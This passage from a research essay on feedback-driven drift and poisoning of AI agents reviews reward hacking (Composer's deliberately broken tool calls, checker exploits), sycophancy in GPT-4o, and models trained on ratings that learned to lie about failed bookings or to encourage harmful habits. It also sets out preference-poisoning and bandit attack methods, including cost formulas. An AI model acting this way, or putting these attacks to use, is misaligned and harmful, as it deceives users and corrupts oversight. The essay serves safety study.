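So far the reviewer has skipped proposals at random. In practice, reviewers may be more likely to skip a confident, well-written proposal. If they skip a share $u_1$ of fluent proposals and a smaller share $u_0$ of plain ones, fluent writing raises the approval rate of a bad proposal by $(u_1-u_0)h$ and that of a good one by $(u_1-u_0)f$. With $h$ at 90% and $f$ at 3%, the bad proposal's approval rate rises 30 times as much as the good one's.

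This doesn't by itself make a bad refund score higher than a good proposal, because the agent's best option is still a proposal that is both fluent and good. But once everything the agent writes is fluent, the reviewer skips more of it, and the gap between good and bad proposals narrows. If reviewers skip 20% of plain proposals and 60% of fluent ones, the bonus at which a bad refund outscores a good proposal drops from 0.70 to 0.35.

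In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verdicts that depend on style. They trained small models on arithmetic problems, such as adding and subtracting three decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except for one planted fault. In some runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

When the checker gave full reward to any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Its accuracy levelled off early because wrong answers with the word also earned full reward. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like computer code and then made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Egashira and colleagues found that collapse was possible even when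 the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

The two words had different effects because pretending to run code interferes with correct arithmetic, while saying "Certainly" doesn't. At the refund company, polite wording would be like "Certainly". A short, confident summary that leaves out the tracking record would be closer to "python", because the agent could earn approval by omitting what the reviewer needs to check.

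Models don't always learn to exploit a fault, though. In the same experiments, a planted fault that worked only half the time gave the model too little advantage to be exploited. Faults that occur naturally can also be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on coding tasks whose weak tests passed some wrong programs but still favoured correct ones on average. The share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any of three model families. But that overall share hid the fact that close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that an inspection before training could have identified.

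A reviewer's lapses would be more like the planted-word experiment if a particular style reliably made people stop reading, and more like the weak-tests experiment if the lapses were scattered.

### Losing a cautious habit by chance

A company can also use a simple form of preference tuning that trains only on approved examples and does not use rejections to make any outputs less likely. If reviewers approve everything, the next policy is trained to imitate a sample of the last policy's outputs, and it loses rare outputs that the sample missed.

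Take an idealised agent that stores a table of actions with their probabilities. On 2% of complaints, it passes the case to a specialist. The company collects 100 approved examples and sets each action's new probability to its share of the sample. The chance that the specialist option doesn't appear is

$$(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.13$$

In that case, its probability becomes zero and stays there, because the agent never produces another example of it. If the company repeats the process, the chance that the option has vanished is a little over half after five rounds and about 70% after ten. Its average probability across many such companies stays at 2%, so there is still no drift on average. But in the long run, agents at 98% of the companies would never consult a specialist, and agents at the other 2% always would.

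Real models don't store actions in separate rows, so what they learn in one situation carries over to others. This may preserve a rare habit or damage it sooner. Larger samples help, because the chance of missing a 2% action in 1,000 examples is about one in 600 million. But a habit that matters in only one complaint in 5,000 would still be missing from 82% of 1,000-example samples.

Accurate feedback doesn't fully prevent this kind of loss. In Rad and colleagues' equations, an action with zero probability stays at zero. When a task has several good solutions, training settles on the one that was most common at the start. That may not matter for a coding exercise, but an agent could lose a slow, careful fallback while its average score improves.

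Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of models that trained on rewards they generated themselves, without an outside check. Across three models, training lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while the average score stayed flat or rose. Chance was probably not the main cause, because such training favours a model's most common answers, but the result still shows that an average score can conceal the loss.

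### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The best-known case of drift in a released product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

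OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In terms of the refund example, OpenAI had added a bonus for pleasing users and reduced the weight of the signal that opposed it.

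OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally had good results. They covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test largely measured the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained to win. A model that had learned to win approval even when that made its advice worse would do well on such a test.

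Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

The episode is strong evidence that tests based on user approval can miss drift, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI released several changes at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. Han and colleagues changed only the weight on the user signal, so the effects they found are easier to attribute to that change.

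### Composer's missing penalties

A reward can also go wrong by leaving some behaviour unscored. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two such faults in the training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and it sometimes writes a tool call that doesn't work. Cursor used to discard examples with broken calls. Composer learned to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

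The other fault involved edits to users' code. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question. Suppose that an accepted edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance then averages −0.2, so asking a question earns more. Asking is sometimes the right choice, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the actual reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and if Cursor had left it alone, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor's staff noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward.

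Cursor argues that training on real use gives a model more ways to cheat but also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated exercise, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to do and are less forgiving, so Cursor treats each attempted cheat as a bug report. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

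This is a good argument for failures that users can see. Someone whose agent keeps asking questions will probably get annoyed, and code that survives in a project is better evidence than a click made before anyone has run it. But the argument depends on users noticing the fault, and approval fatigue makes them less likely to notice. Code with a hidden security flaw could stay in a project for months and count as a success.

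### Can training teach a model to mislead its raters?

An agent that earns approval for convincing people could become better at convincing them when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of this, but its results now need a substantial correction.

Wen and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of errors that reviewers caught fell from 59% to 35% in one version of the story task and from 70% to 52% on programs. Reviewers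 spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so less effort doesn't explain the fall.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model that scored its arguments didn't see the story, so it had little basis for scoring them except how persuasive they sounded.

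Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward hacking didn't return. They repeated only one of the three experiments and none of the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often lack complete information too.

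The reviewers' catch rate did fall for those models, but this can't show that ordinary training has this effect. It is consistent with the narrower claim that training favours persuasion when the source of the reward has no access to the evidence. A reviewer who approves a refund without opening the tracking record is in much the same position as that reward model.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on feedback from users can create an incentive to mislead them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, a booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the failure, and it learned to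 claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. When a second model removed harmful-looking conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but still talked users out of the trip.

In another scenario, users described a temptation such as drug use, and some of them gave good ratings for encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to be exploitable, so the study shows what such feedback can teach a model but not how often real users give it.

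More recent work on sycophancy makes it possible to predict which way training will push. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when training pushes gently, a model becomes more sycophantic if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{agrees with the user's mistake}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{corrects it}\,]$$

where the averages cover answers the model might already give. Like $b > h - f$, this compares the average rewards of two kinds of behaviour. When training pushes hard, a few answers with very high rewards can decide the result instead.

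To find out how common the condition is, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Optimising for human preferences can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what the preferences reward.

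Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who asks the question rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief will favour replies that repeat it. Many approvals of agents' work fit this case, because they come from the user who requested the work.

Sycophancy can also make a reviewer's objections look more useful than they are. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model giving in to a mistaken challenge looks the same from outside as a model correcting a real error. If a reviewer wrongly objects to a good refund and the agent withdraws it, the reviewer may conclude that the review worked.

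### Could the agent wear down its own reviewers?

If approval rewards a style that discourages checking, the agent may produce more of that style, people may check less, and their approvals may train the next version further in the same direction. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop. It could arise without developers intending it, wherever they measure approval but want well-checked decisions. The person giving the approvals would then become the part of the reward system that the agent can exploit.

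Such a loop could reach a tipping point when the threshold for bad refunds falls below the speed bonus. Suppose a careful reader, with $h$ at 90% and $f$ at 3%, skips 20% of proposals at first, then 60% and finally 90% as they become easier to skim. The threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and then to 0.087. A speed bonus of 0.1 has no harmful effect in the first two stages but makes bad refunds profitable in the third, although the company never changed it.

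Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or presenting unsupported results. That research supports the possibility of concealment, but the idea that an agent would time its failures for a tired reviewer is speculation.

Researchers have measured several links in this loop separately, but nobody has reported training an agent on tired reviewers' approvals and then measuring whether its new behaviour made reviewers catch fewer problems.

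| Link | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch less as prompts accumulate | Anthropic's testers | Measured, but by comparing different people |
| Feedback can favour agreement over correction | Shapira and colleagues | Measured in reward models |
| Training on user approval changes an agent's style | Han and colleagues; GPT-4o | Measured with real users; several possible causes for GPT-4o |
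| Training makes wrong answers harder to catch | Wen and colleagues | Measured with people, but in a flawed set-up |
| The new style makes reviewers check less over time | Mitchell and colleagues | Conjecture |
| Their weaker approvals push the next version further | Mitchell and colleagues | Conjecture |

One objection is that people could give low ratings to work that is hard to check, and training would then remove it. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes people's preferences are a good guide to the quality of their oversight, when users tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even if these lead them to rely on the system too much. They accept that preference training can help if developers also check the approvals against an independent measure. The objection has some force when reviewers are attentive. If they reject refund proposals without a tracking record, the agent will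 learn to include one, which makes later proposals easier to check.

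## How deliberately false feedback changes a model

An attacker can put every false verdict where it does the most damage, whereas a tired reviewer's mistakes can fall anywhere. Suppose the refund company trains its agent on 10,000 verdicts and someone reverses 100 of them. Reversing a random share $q$ of verdicts multiplies the gap between the approval rates of good and bad proposals, $h-f$, by $1-2q$. If the 100 reversals are random, 98% of the gap remains. If they all fall among the 150 verdicts on one courier's parcels, two-thirds of those verdicts are false and the factor for that courier is −0.33, which makes the gap negative. Rad and colleagues showed that bad actions take over when the gap is negative, so training would favour bad refunds for this courier while the company's overall figures barely changed.

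### What the attacker controls

The damage depends on which parts of a training example the attacker controls. A corrupt reviewer at the refund company controls only the labels, because customers write the complaints and the agent writes the proposals. A customer who writes complaints and rates the replies controls the prompt and the label, but not the reply. A contractor who sells the company ready-made training data controls whole examples.

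Early research on poisoned preference data mostly assumed an attacker with a lot of control. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned human feedback to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In 2024, *PoisonBench*, by Fu and colleagues, tested how well preference data could carry such attacks. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues object that such studies typically assume an attacker who writes both the question and the answer. An ordinary chatbot user can't write the model's reply or edit the training set, the two abilities that matter most in those studies.

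Changing labels alone may be enough, though. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) derives bounds on the cost of reversing enough preference labels to achieve the attacker's goal, and suggests that models with fewer internal features may be cheaper to attack. Its proofs assume that the attacker knows the exact structure of the reward function. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) treats the threat as plausible because an attacker who reverses existing labels doesn't need to add many new ones, and it offers training methods that trim or reweight the data.

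### From a rating to a change in the weights

Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[1 - \sigma\bigl(v\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

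Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's reply, and $v$ is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, so $r_\theta$ starts at zero and rises as the reply becomes more likely. The term $z_0$ is the average of the same log-ratio over the model's own replies, and subtracting it corrects for general drift away from the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting $\beta$, which was 0.1 in these experiments, determines how soon the loss levels off as the model moves away from the reference.

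At the start of training, the slope of $\sigma$ is 1/4. If $z_0$ is held fixed, one rating therefore moves the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{v\beta}{4}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the policy-gradient update again, with a score of plus or minus $\beta/4$, and it gives a false rating the same weight as an honest one.

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of replies, of which a rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$:

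$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma(\beta m)\bigr], \qquad m = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. Each pair moves the weights by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,b$, where $b$ is the gradient of the preferred reply's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected reply's. As the model learns the preference, $m$ grows and the update shrinks.

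If an attacker reverses the label, the update becomes $-\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)\,b$. Since $\sigma(\beta m)$ and $\sigma(-\beta m)$ add up to 1, the reversal changes the update by exactly $-\beta b$. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that for log-linear models, a simple class, this change is the same at every stage of training. An attacker can therefore choose reversals whose changes point in the same direction and add up. In a neural network, $b$ changes as the weights do, so the sum is less predictable.

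### Why a few consistent ratings can outweigh many others

Honest ratings on the same question do resist false ones. Suppose that for one pair of replies, $n_h$ raters label it honestly and $n_f$ reverse the label. The updates balance when

$$n_h\,\sigma(-\beta m) = n_f\,\sigma(\beta m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e^{\beta m} = \frac{n_h}{n_f}$$

With 90 honest labels and 10 false ones, $m$ is positive and training favours the honest reply. But if no honest rater has labelled that question, $n_h$ is zero and nothing offsets the false labels, however many people have rated other questions.

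The same reasoning applies to a whole training set. Call the direction in which the attacker wants to move the weights the target direction, and suppose each of $n_p$ poisoned examples moves them a distance $c$ along it. Each of $n_c$ honest examples moves them back by $\mu$ on average, with random variation of size $s$. The total movement is roughly

$$n_p c - n_c\mu \pm s\sqrt{n_c}$$

If 100 poisoned examples each push a model toward a false claim by $c$, their combined effect is $100c$. If the model also learns from 10,000 honest examples unrelated to the claim, their average push against it, $\mu$, is zero. With a standard deviation $s$ of a tenth of $c$, their random effects add up to about $10c$, far less than the attacker's $100c$. But if $\mu$ were only a hundredth of $c$, the honest examples would cancel the attack. That would happen if one honest rating in 100 opposed the false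 claim as directly as each poisoned rating supported it. An attacker therefore has a much better chance with an obscure subject than with one that many people rate.

In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They hypothesize that the length of training is part of the reason. Their multiple-choice experiments went through the data once, so each poisoned example contributed one update regardless of how many honest examples there were.

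The share matters more if training runs for a fixed number of steps, because extra honest data then leaves fewer steps for the poison. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, analyse this case. Let $\psi_p$ and $\psi_c$ be the average effects of poisoned and clean examples in the attacker's direction, and $\kappa$ the average effect that guarantees a reversed preference. The number of poisoned examples per clean one, $\rho$, must then satisfy

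$$\rho > \frac{\kappa - \psi_c}{\psi_p - \kappa}$$

If clean examples are neutral and $\kappa$ is a tenth of $\psi_p$, one poisoned example for every nine clean ones is enough for the attack to succeed, and fewer could also work.

### The LLM Hypnosis experiments

Hillel and colleagues asked whether an ordinary user could plant a false belief in a model using only prompts and ratings. Their attacker writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, then rates the false one up and the true one down. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to reward, and ratings could do little to increase an answer it already gave every time. GPT-5, a commercial model, produced the unwanted answer in 43% of trials with such prompts. The researchers didn't train GPT-5, so this result covers only the first step of the attack.

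The researchers trained two open models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and the main figures are for Zephyr. The usual training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. A script assembled the poisoned records from prepared answers to simulate a user's history, so no live product was involved.

One target was the false claim that a made-up animal existed. Zephyr chose this claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and 51% afterwards. The figure after training was 65% when the poisoned prompts included the question that the attacker wanted to influence. Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the change.

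False financial headlines were easier to plant. Before poisoning, the model chose them 34% of the time, probably because small models guess when they don't know the answer. Poisoning raised the rate to 80.7%, and it was still 73% with only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones.

The researchers also rewarded code that skipped a security check when connecting to a server, which could let an eavesdropper intercept the data. The model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended answers. This is the most worrying result for coding agents because the insecure program still runs and a user may see nothing wrong.

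The model rarely repeated the false facts when it had to answer in its own words. When training sets had 1,000 to 5,000 examples and up to 40% were poisoned, it reverted to the facts it had learned earlier. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the falsehood. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen something a model can already do, such as writing insecure code, than replace a fact it has learned.

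The multiple-choice and open-ended figures also come from different training runs. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and went through the data three times to keep the model from collapsing. The gentler training may therefore explain some of the gap.

The attacker's limited control was probably a larger obstacle. When the researchers put false answers to plain questions directly into the training set, again at 10% of 2,000 examples, the model repeated the falsehood on 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open-ended ones. An attacker who could only submit prompts and ratings had to teach the falsehood through an artificial prompt, and most of the effect didn't carry over to plain questions.

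The effect was also small under DPO, with the false claim appearing in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. These figures support the conclusion that DPO isn't immune. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to the one under KTO and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the loss function, which is a broader claim than the figures support.

### When a learned preference doesn't reach the output

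An October 2026 experiment helps to explain the weak results under DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two open models on preference data in which 10% of the pairs, supplied whole by the attacker, favoured a reply that was negative about AI. After training, the models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's reply in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs. But they took a negative stance in only 30% and 7% of their answers to new questions about AI, up from 1%.

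DPO rewards a model for making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other reply, which can happen even if the preferred reply stays rare. For example, training might cut the probability of the attacker's preferred reply from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 and that of the other reply from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The attacker's reply is then five times as likely as the other, but the model writes it half as often as before. Wu and colleagues propose this emphasis on relative preference as one possible explanation.

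Their main experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the answers it is given. The attacks succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. A company that trains its agent to imitate approved outputs uses the same kind of method. If an attacker can get bad outputs approved, that company may be more exposed than one that uses DPO.

Poisoned data does sometimes change a model's answers after DPO. Jian and Yang attacked models that take both images and text. They added correctly labeled training pairs whose images contained changes too small for people to notice. With 2% of the data poisoned, a model with 2 billion parameters identified photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden 79.8% of the time and called red traffic lights green 98% of the time. With 5% poisoned, it called red cars blue 66.5% of the time. These were open-ended answers to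 questions about new, unaltered images, and the model's general abilities hardly changed.

The answers were short and had an obvious alternative, which may be why the preference carried over so well. Reversing labels worked about as well, with rates of 83.8%, 98.5% and 64.0% on the same three tasks. The hidden changes therefore didn't make the attack much stronger, but they did make it harder to find, because a company that checked only the labels would see that they were all correct.

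| Attacker and training method | Share poisoned | Prefers attacker's answer in a comparison | Gives it in a free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues: prompts and labels, KTO, false fact | 10% | 51–65% | Rarely |
| Hillel and colleagues: prompts and labels, KTO, insecure code | 10% | 53% | 60% |
| Hillel and colleagues: whole examples, KTO, false fact | 10% | 97% | 93% |
| Hillel and colleagues: prompts and labels, DPO, false fact | 10% | 11% | 5% |
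| Wu and colleagues: whole examples, DPO, two models | 10% | 98.7% and 99.6% | 30% and 7% |
| Jian and Yang: altered images, DPO, two tasks | 2% | Not reported | 79.8% and 98% |
| Jian and Yang: altered images, DPO, third task | 5% | Not reported | 66.5% |

The comparisons aren't uniform, since Wu and colleagues measured preferences on the training pairs and Hillel and colleagues used new questions. Even so, testing a model by having it choose between two answers can greatly overstate an attack's effect on its ordinary behaviour, though for insecure code this method slightly understated the effect.

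### Steering a learner that keeps choosing

Preference tuning usually uses a fixed collection of ratings. An agent that learns continuously also chooses which actions to try next, and an attacker can exploit that choice. Researchers study this problem with bandits, simple learners that repeatedly pick one of several actions and see a reward only for that action.

Imagine that the refund agent must choose between paying a refund and consulting a specialist, and that consulting earns more approvals. A common method, known as ε-greedy, usually picks the action with the best average so far and occasionally tries one at random. If the chance of a random try in round $t$ is $cK/t$, where $K$ is the number of actions and $c$ a constant, the expected number of random tries over $T$ rounds is about

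$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{cK}{t} \approx cK\log T$$

A corrupt reviewer who wants the agent to issue refunds can rate refunds honestly and give a falsely low rating whenever the agent consults a specialist. Once the average rating for consulting a specialist falls below the average for refunds, the agent consults one only when it picks an option at random, so the reviewer rarely has to falsify another rating.

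Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved that an attack of this kind works even if the attacker doesn't know the true average rewards. For ε-greedy, the leading term of its total cost is proportional to

$$\Bigl(\sum_i \Delta_i\Bigr)\log T$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much better action $i$ really is than the attacker's choice, and cost means the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. Improving the refund's rewards instead would be far more expensive, because the attacker would have to pay in nearly every round.

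In a simulation with two actions, the learner picked the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without the attack. With the settings used there, the learner tries an action at random about 10 times in a run of that length, and only about 14 times in a run 100 times as long. Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB, a method that gives each action a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. In ten million rounds, the UCB learner only twice chose an action other than the one the attacker wanted.

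Later work reduced the total change to the feedback that such attacks require, or made the attacks more general. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the growth of this total to $\sqrt{\log T}$ over $T$ rounds and proved that an attacker can do very little better. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) describes an attack that adapts to the learner and still requires a total change that grows logarithmically.

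The attacker in these results can change any reward by any amount, but real feedback has limits. For example, a reviewer can't give a proposal an approval score of minus 40. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) therefore argues for studying fake users, who can add only ratings that the system accepts.

Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) restrict the attacker further in *Beyond Reward Suppression*. Their attacker adds fake ratings to the historical data that a UCB learner starts from, and can do nothing after release. If the attacker's favourite has good genuine ratings, adding bad ratings for its rivals is enough, and the number of fake ratings needed grows in proportion to $K\log T$. If the favourite's genuine ratings are near the bottom of the scale, the attacker can't push the rivals far enough below it and must add good ratings for the favourite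 too. Genuine bad ratings then dilute the fake good ones for as long as the learner keeps picking the favourite.

Suppose the attacker wants to keep the favourite's average a distance $\rho$ above the bottom of the scale. On a scale of length $R$, where $\sigma$ now measures the random variation in ratings, the number of fake ratings needed is approximately

$$\frac{T\rho}{R} + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}$$

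The left-hand term counts the fake praise, and the right-hand term counts the fake bad ratings for rivals. Raising $\rho$ requires more praise but fewer bad ratings. At the value of $\rho$ that minimizes the total, two-thirds of the fake ratings are praise, and the total grows as $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$.

An attacker can need a large number of fake ratings even when that number grows slowly. With ten actions, a scale from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ at 0.5 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake ratings for a favourite whose genuine ratings are at the very bottom of the scale, or 12% of the rounds. For a billion rounds it gives 14 million, or 1.4%. Promoting a mediocre action takes far fewer fake ratings. A favourite whose genuine ratings were halfway up the scale would need only about 1,100 for a million rounds.

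Zeng and colleagues tested the attack with film ratings. In every round after release, the learner picked a film that only 11 of 669 viewers had rated highly. The analysis assumes that the learner starts with little genuine data and trusts all its data, which makes the attack easier. The motive is realistic, though. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and reimbursed their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

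Better learning methods can limit the damage but not remove it. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that an attacker with budget $C$ can make any bandit method lose reward in proportion to $KC$, and gives methods whose losses match this bound. Against these methods, an attacker with a small budget can do little harm, unlike in the attacks on ε-greedy and UCB.

The bandit results don't transfer directly to language models, which share weights between situations instead of keeping a separate average for each action. But an agent trained on approvals can be vulnerable to the same strategy. If a corrupt reviewer rejects the few cases in which the agent consults a specialist, the agent will consult specialists less often, and honest reviewers will have fewer chances to approve those consultations.

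### Leading an agent by its own likes

An attacker can also influence learning without giving any false ratings, by choosing what there is to rate. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulated AI agents that manage a person's social media account. A recommendation system picks posts for the agent, the agent likes some of them, and the system uses those likes to pick more. It scores each post $p$ as

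$$\text{sim}(u,p)\times\bigl(1 + \text{average similarity of } p \text{ to recently liked posts}\bigr)$$

where $\text{sim}(u,p)$ is the post's similarity to the user's profile. The attacker plants a series of posts that starts close to the user's interests and moves away in small steps. When the agent likes posts from one step, those from the next score higher.

Suppose a genuine post has a profile similarity of 0.80 and a planted one 0.68, so the genuine post scores higher at first. After the agent has liked several posts almost identical to the planted one, the planted post scores about $0.68 \times 2 = 1.36$ and the genuine one about $0.80 \times (1 + 0.80 \times 0.68) = 1.24$.

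Xing and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on 50 user profiles, with 2,000 genuine posts and 200 planted ones. On average, posts from the last step filled half the agent's feed after about 180 to 250 of the 400 rounds, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller version, liked the planted posts about as often as it liked genuine posts on the shortlist, so the planted posts didn't have to be especially attractive.

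In this experiment, the recommendation system learned from the agents' honest likes, while the agents' own weights didn't change. The simulation left out the popularity and age of posts, which real platforms may use, and including them could weaken the effect. If an agent kept notes on what it read, the planted posts could also influence its memory.

### From small open models to commercial systems

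None of these preference-tuning experiments poisoned a commercial model in use. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and researchers assembled the training data themselves. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have private safeguards that outsiders can't test, such as filters on user feedback. A false rating also has less influence when a company combines ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

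Larger models aren't reliably safer in the available tests. Jian and Yang found that, within one model family, a 2-billion-parameter model was easier to attack than an 8-billion-parameter one on traffic lights but harder to attack on car colours. This comparison is too small to predict how a model hundreds of times larger would behave.

The most important unknown is whether an attacker needs a certain number of false ratings or a certain share. Suppose a company trains on 10 million ratings. If 100 false ones are enough however large the dataset is, a single determined user could supply them. If the attacker needs 1% of the data, that means 100,000 false ratings, which would probably require many accounts and be more likely to be discovered. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that the number is nearly constant, but the poison in their own experiments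 never made up less than about 1% of the data, so those experiments don't show that 100 ratings would change a commercial model.

There is better evidence that user feedback is used to train widely used models. Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back both used people's clicks in training. Those users weren't trying to corrupt anything, so the cases don't show that a small group could choose what a model learns.

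Rubber-stamping would help an attacker, because it weakens the honest ratings that offset the false ones. Suppose 100 false verdicts concern one kind of refund, and honest reviewers judge good and bad examples of it in equal numbers. If reviewers catch a share $h$ of bad refunds and wrongly reject a share $f$ of good ones, each honest verdict favours good refunds by $h-f$ on average, so offsetting the false verdicts takes about $100/(h-f)$ honest ones. That is about 115 if reviewers catch 90% of bad refunds and wrongly reject 3% of good ones, but about 940 if they catch only 13.6% and wrongly reject the same 3%.

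## How unsafe habits spread through memory and example

An agent with fixed weights can still drift if its memory fills with bad lessons. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this problem. In its example, an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter looks up its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

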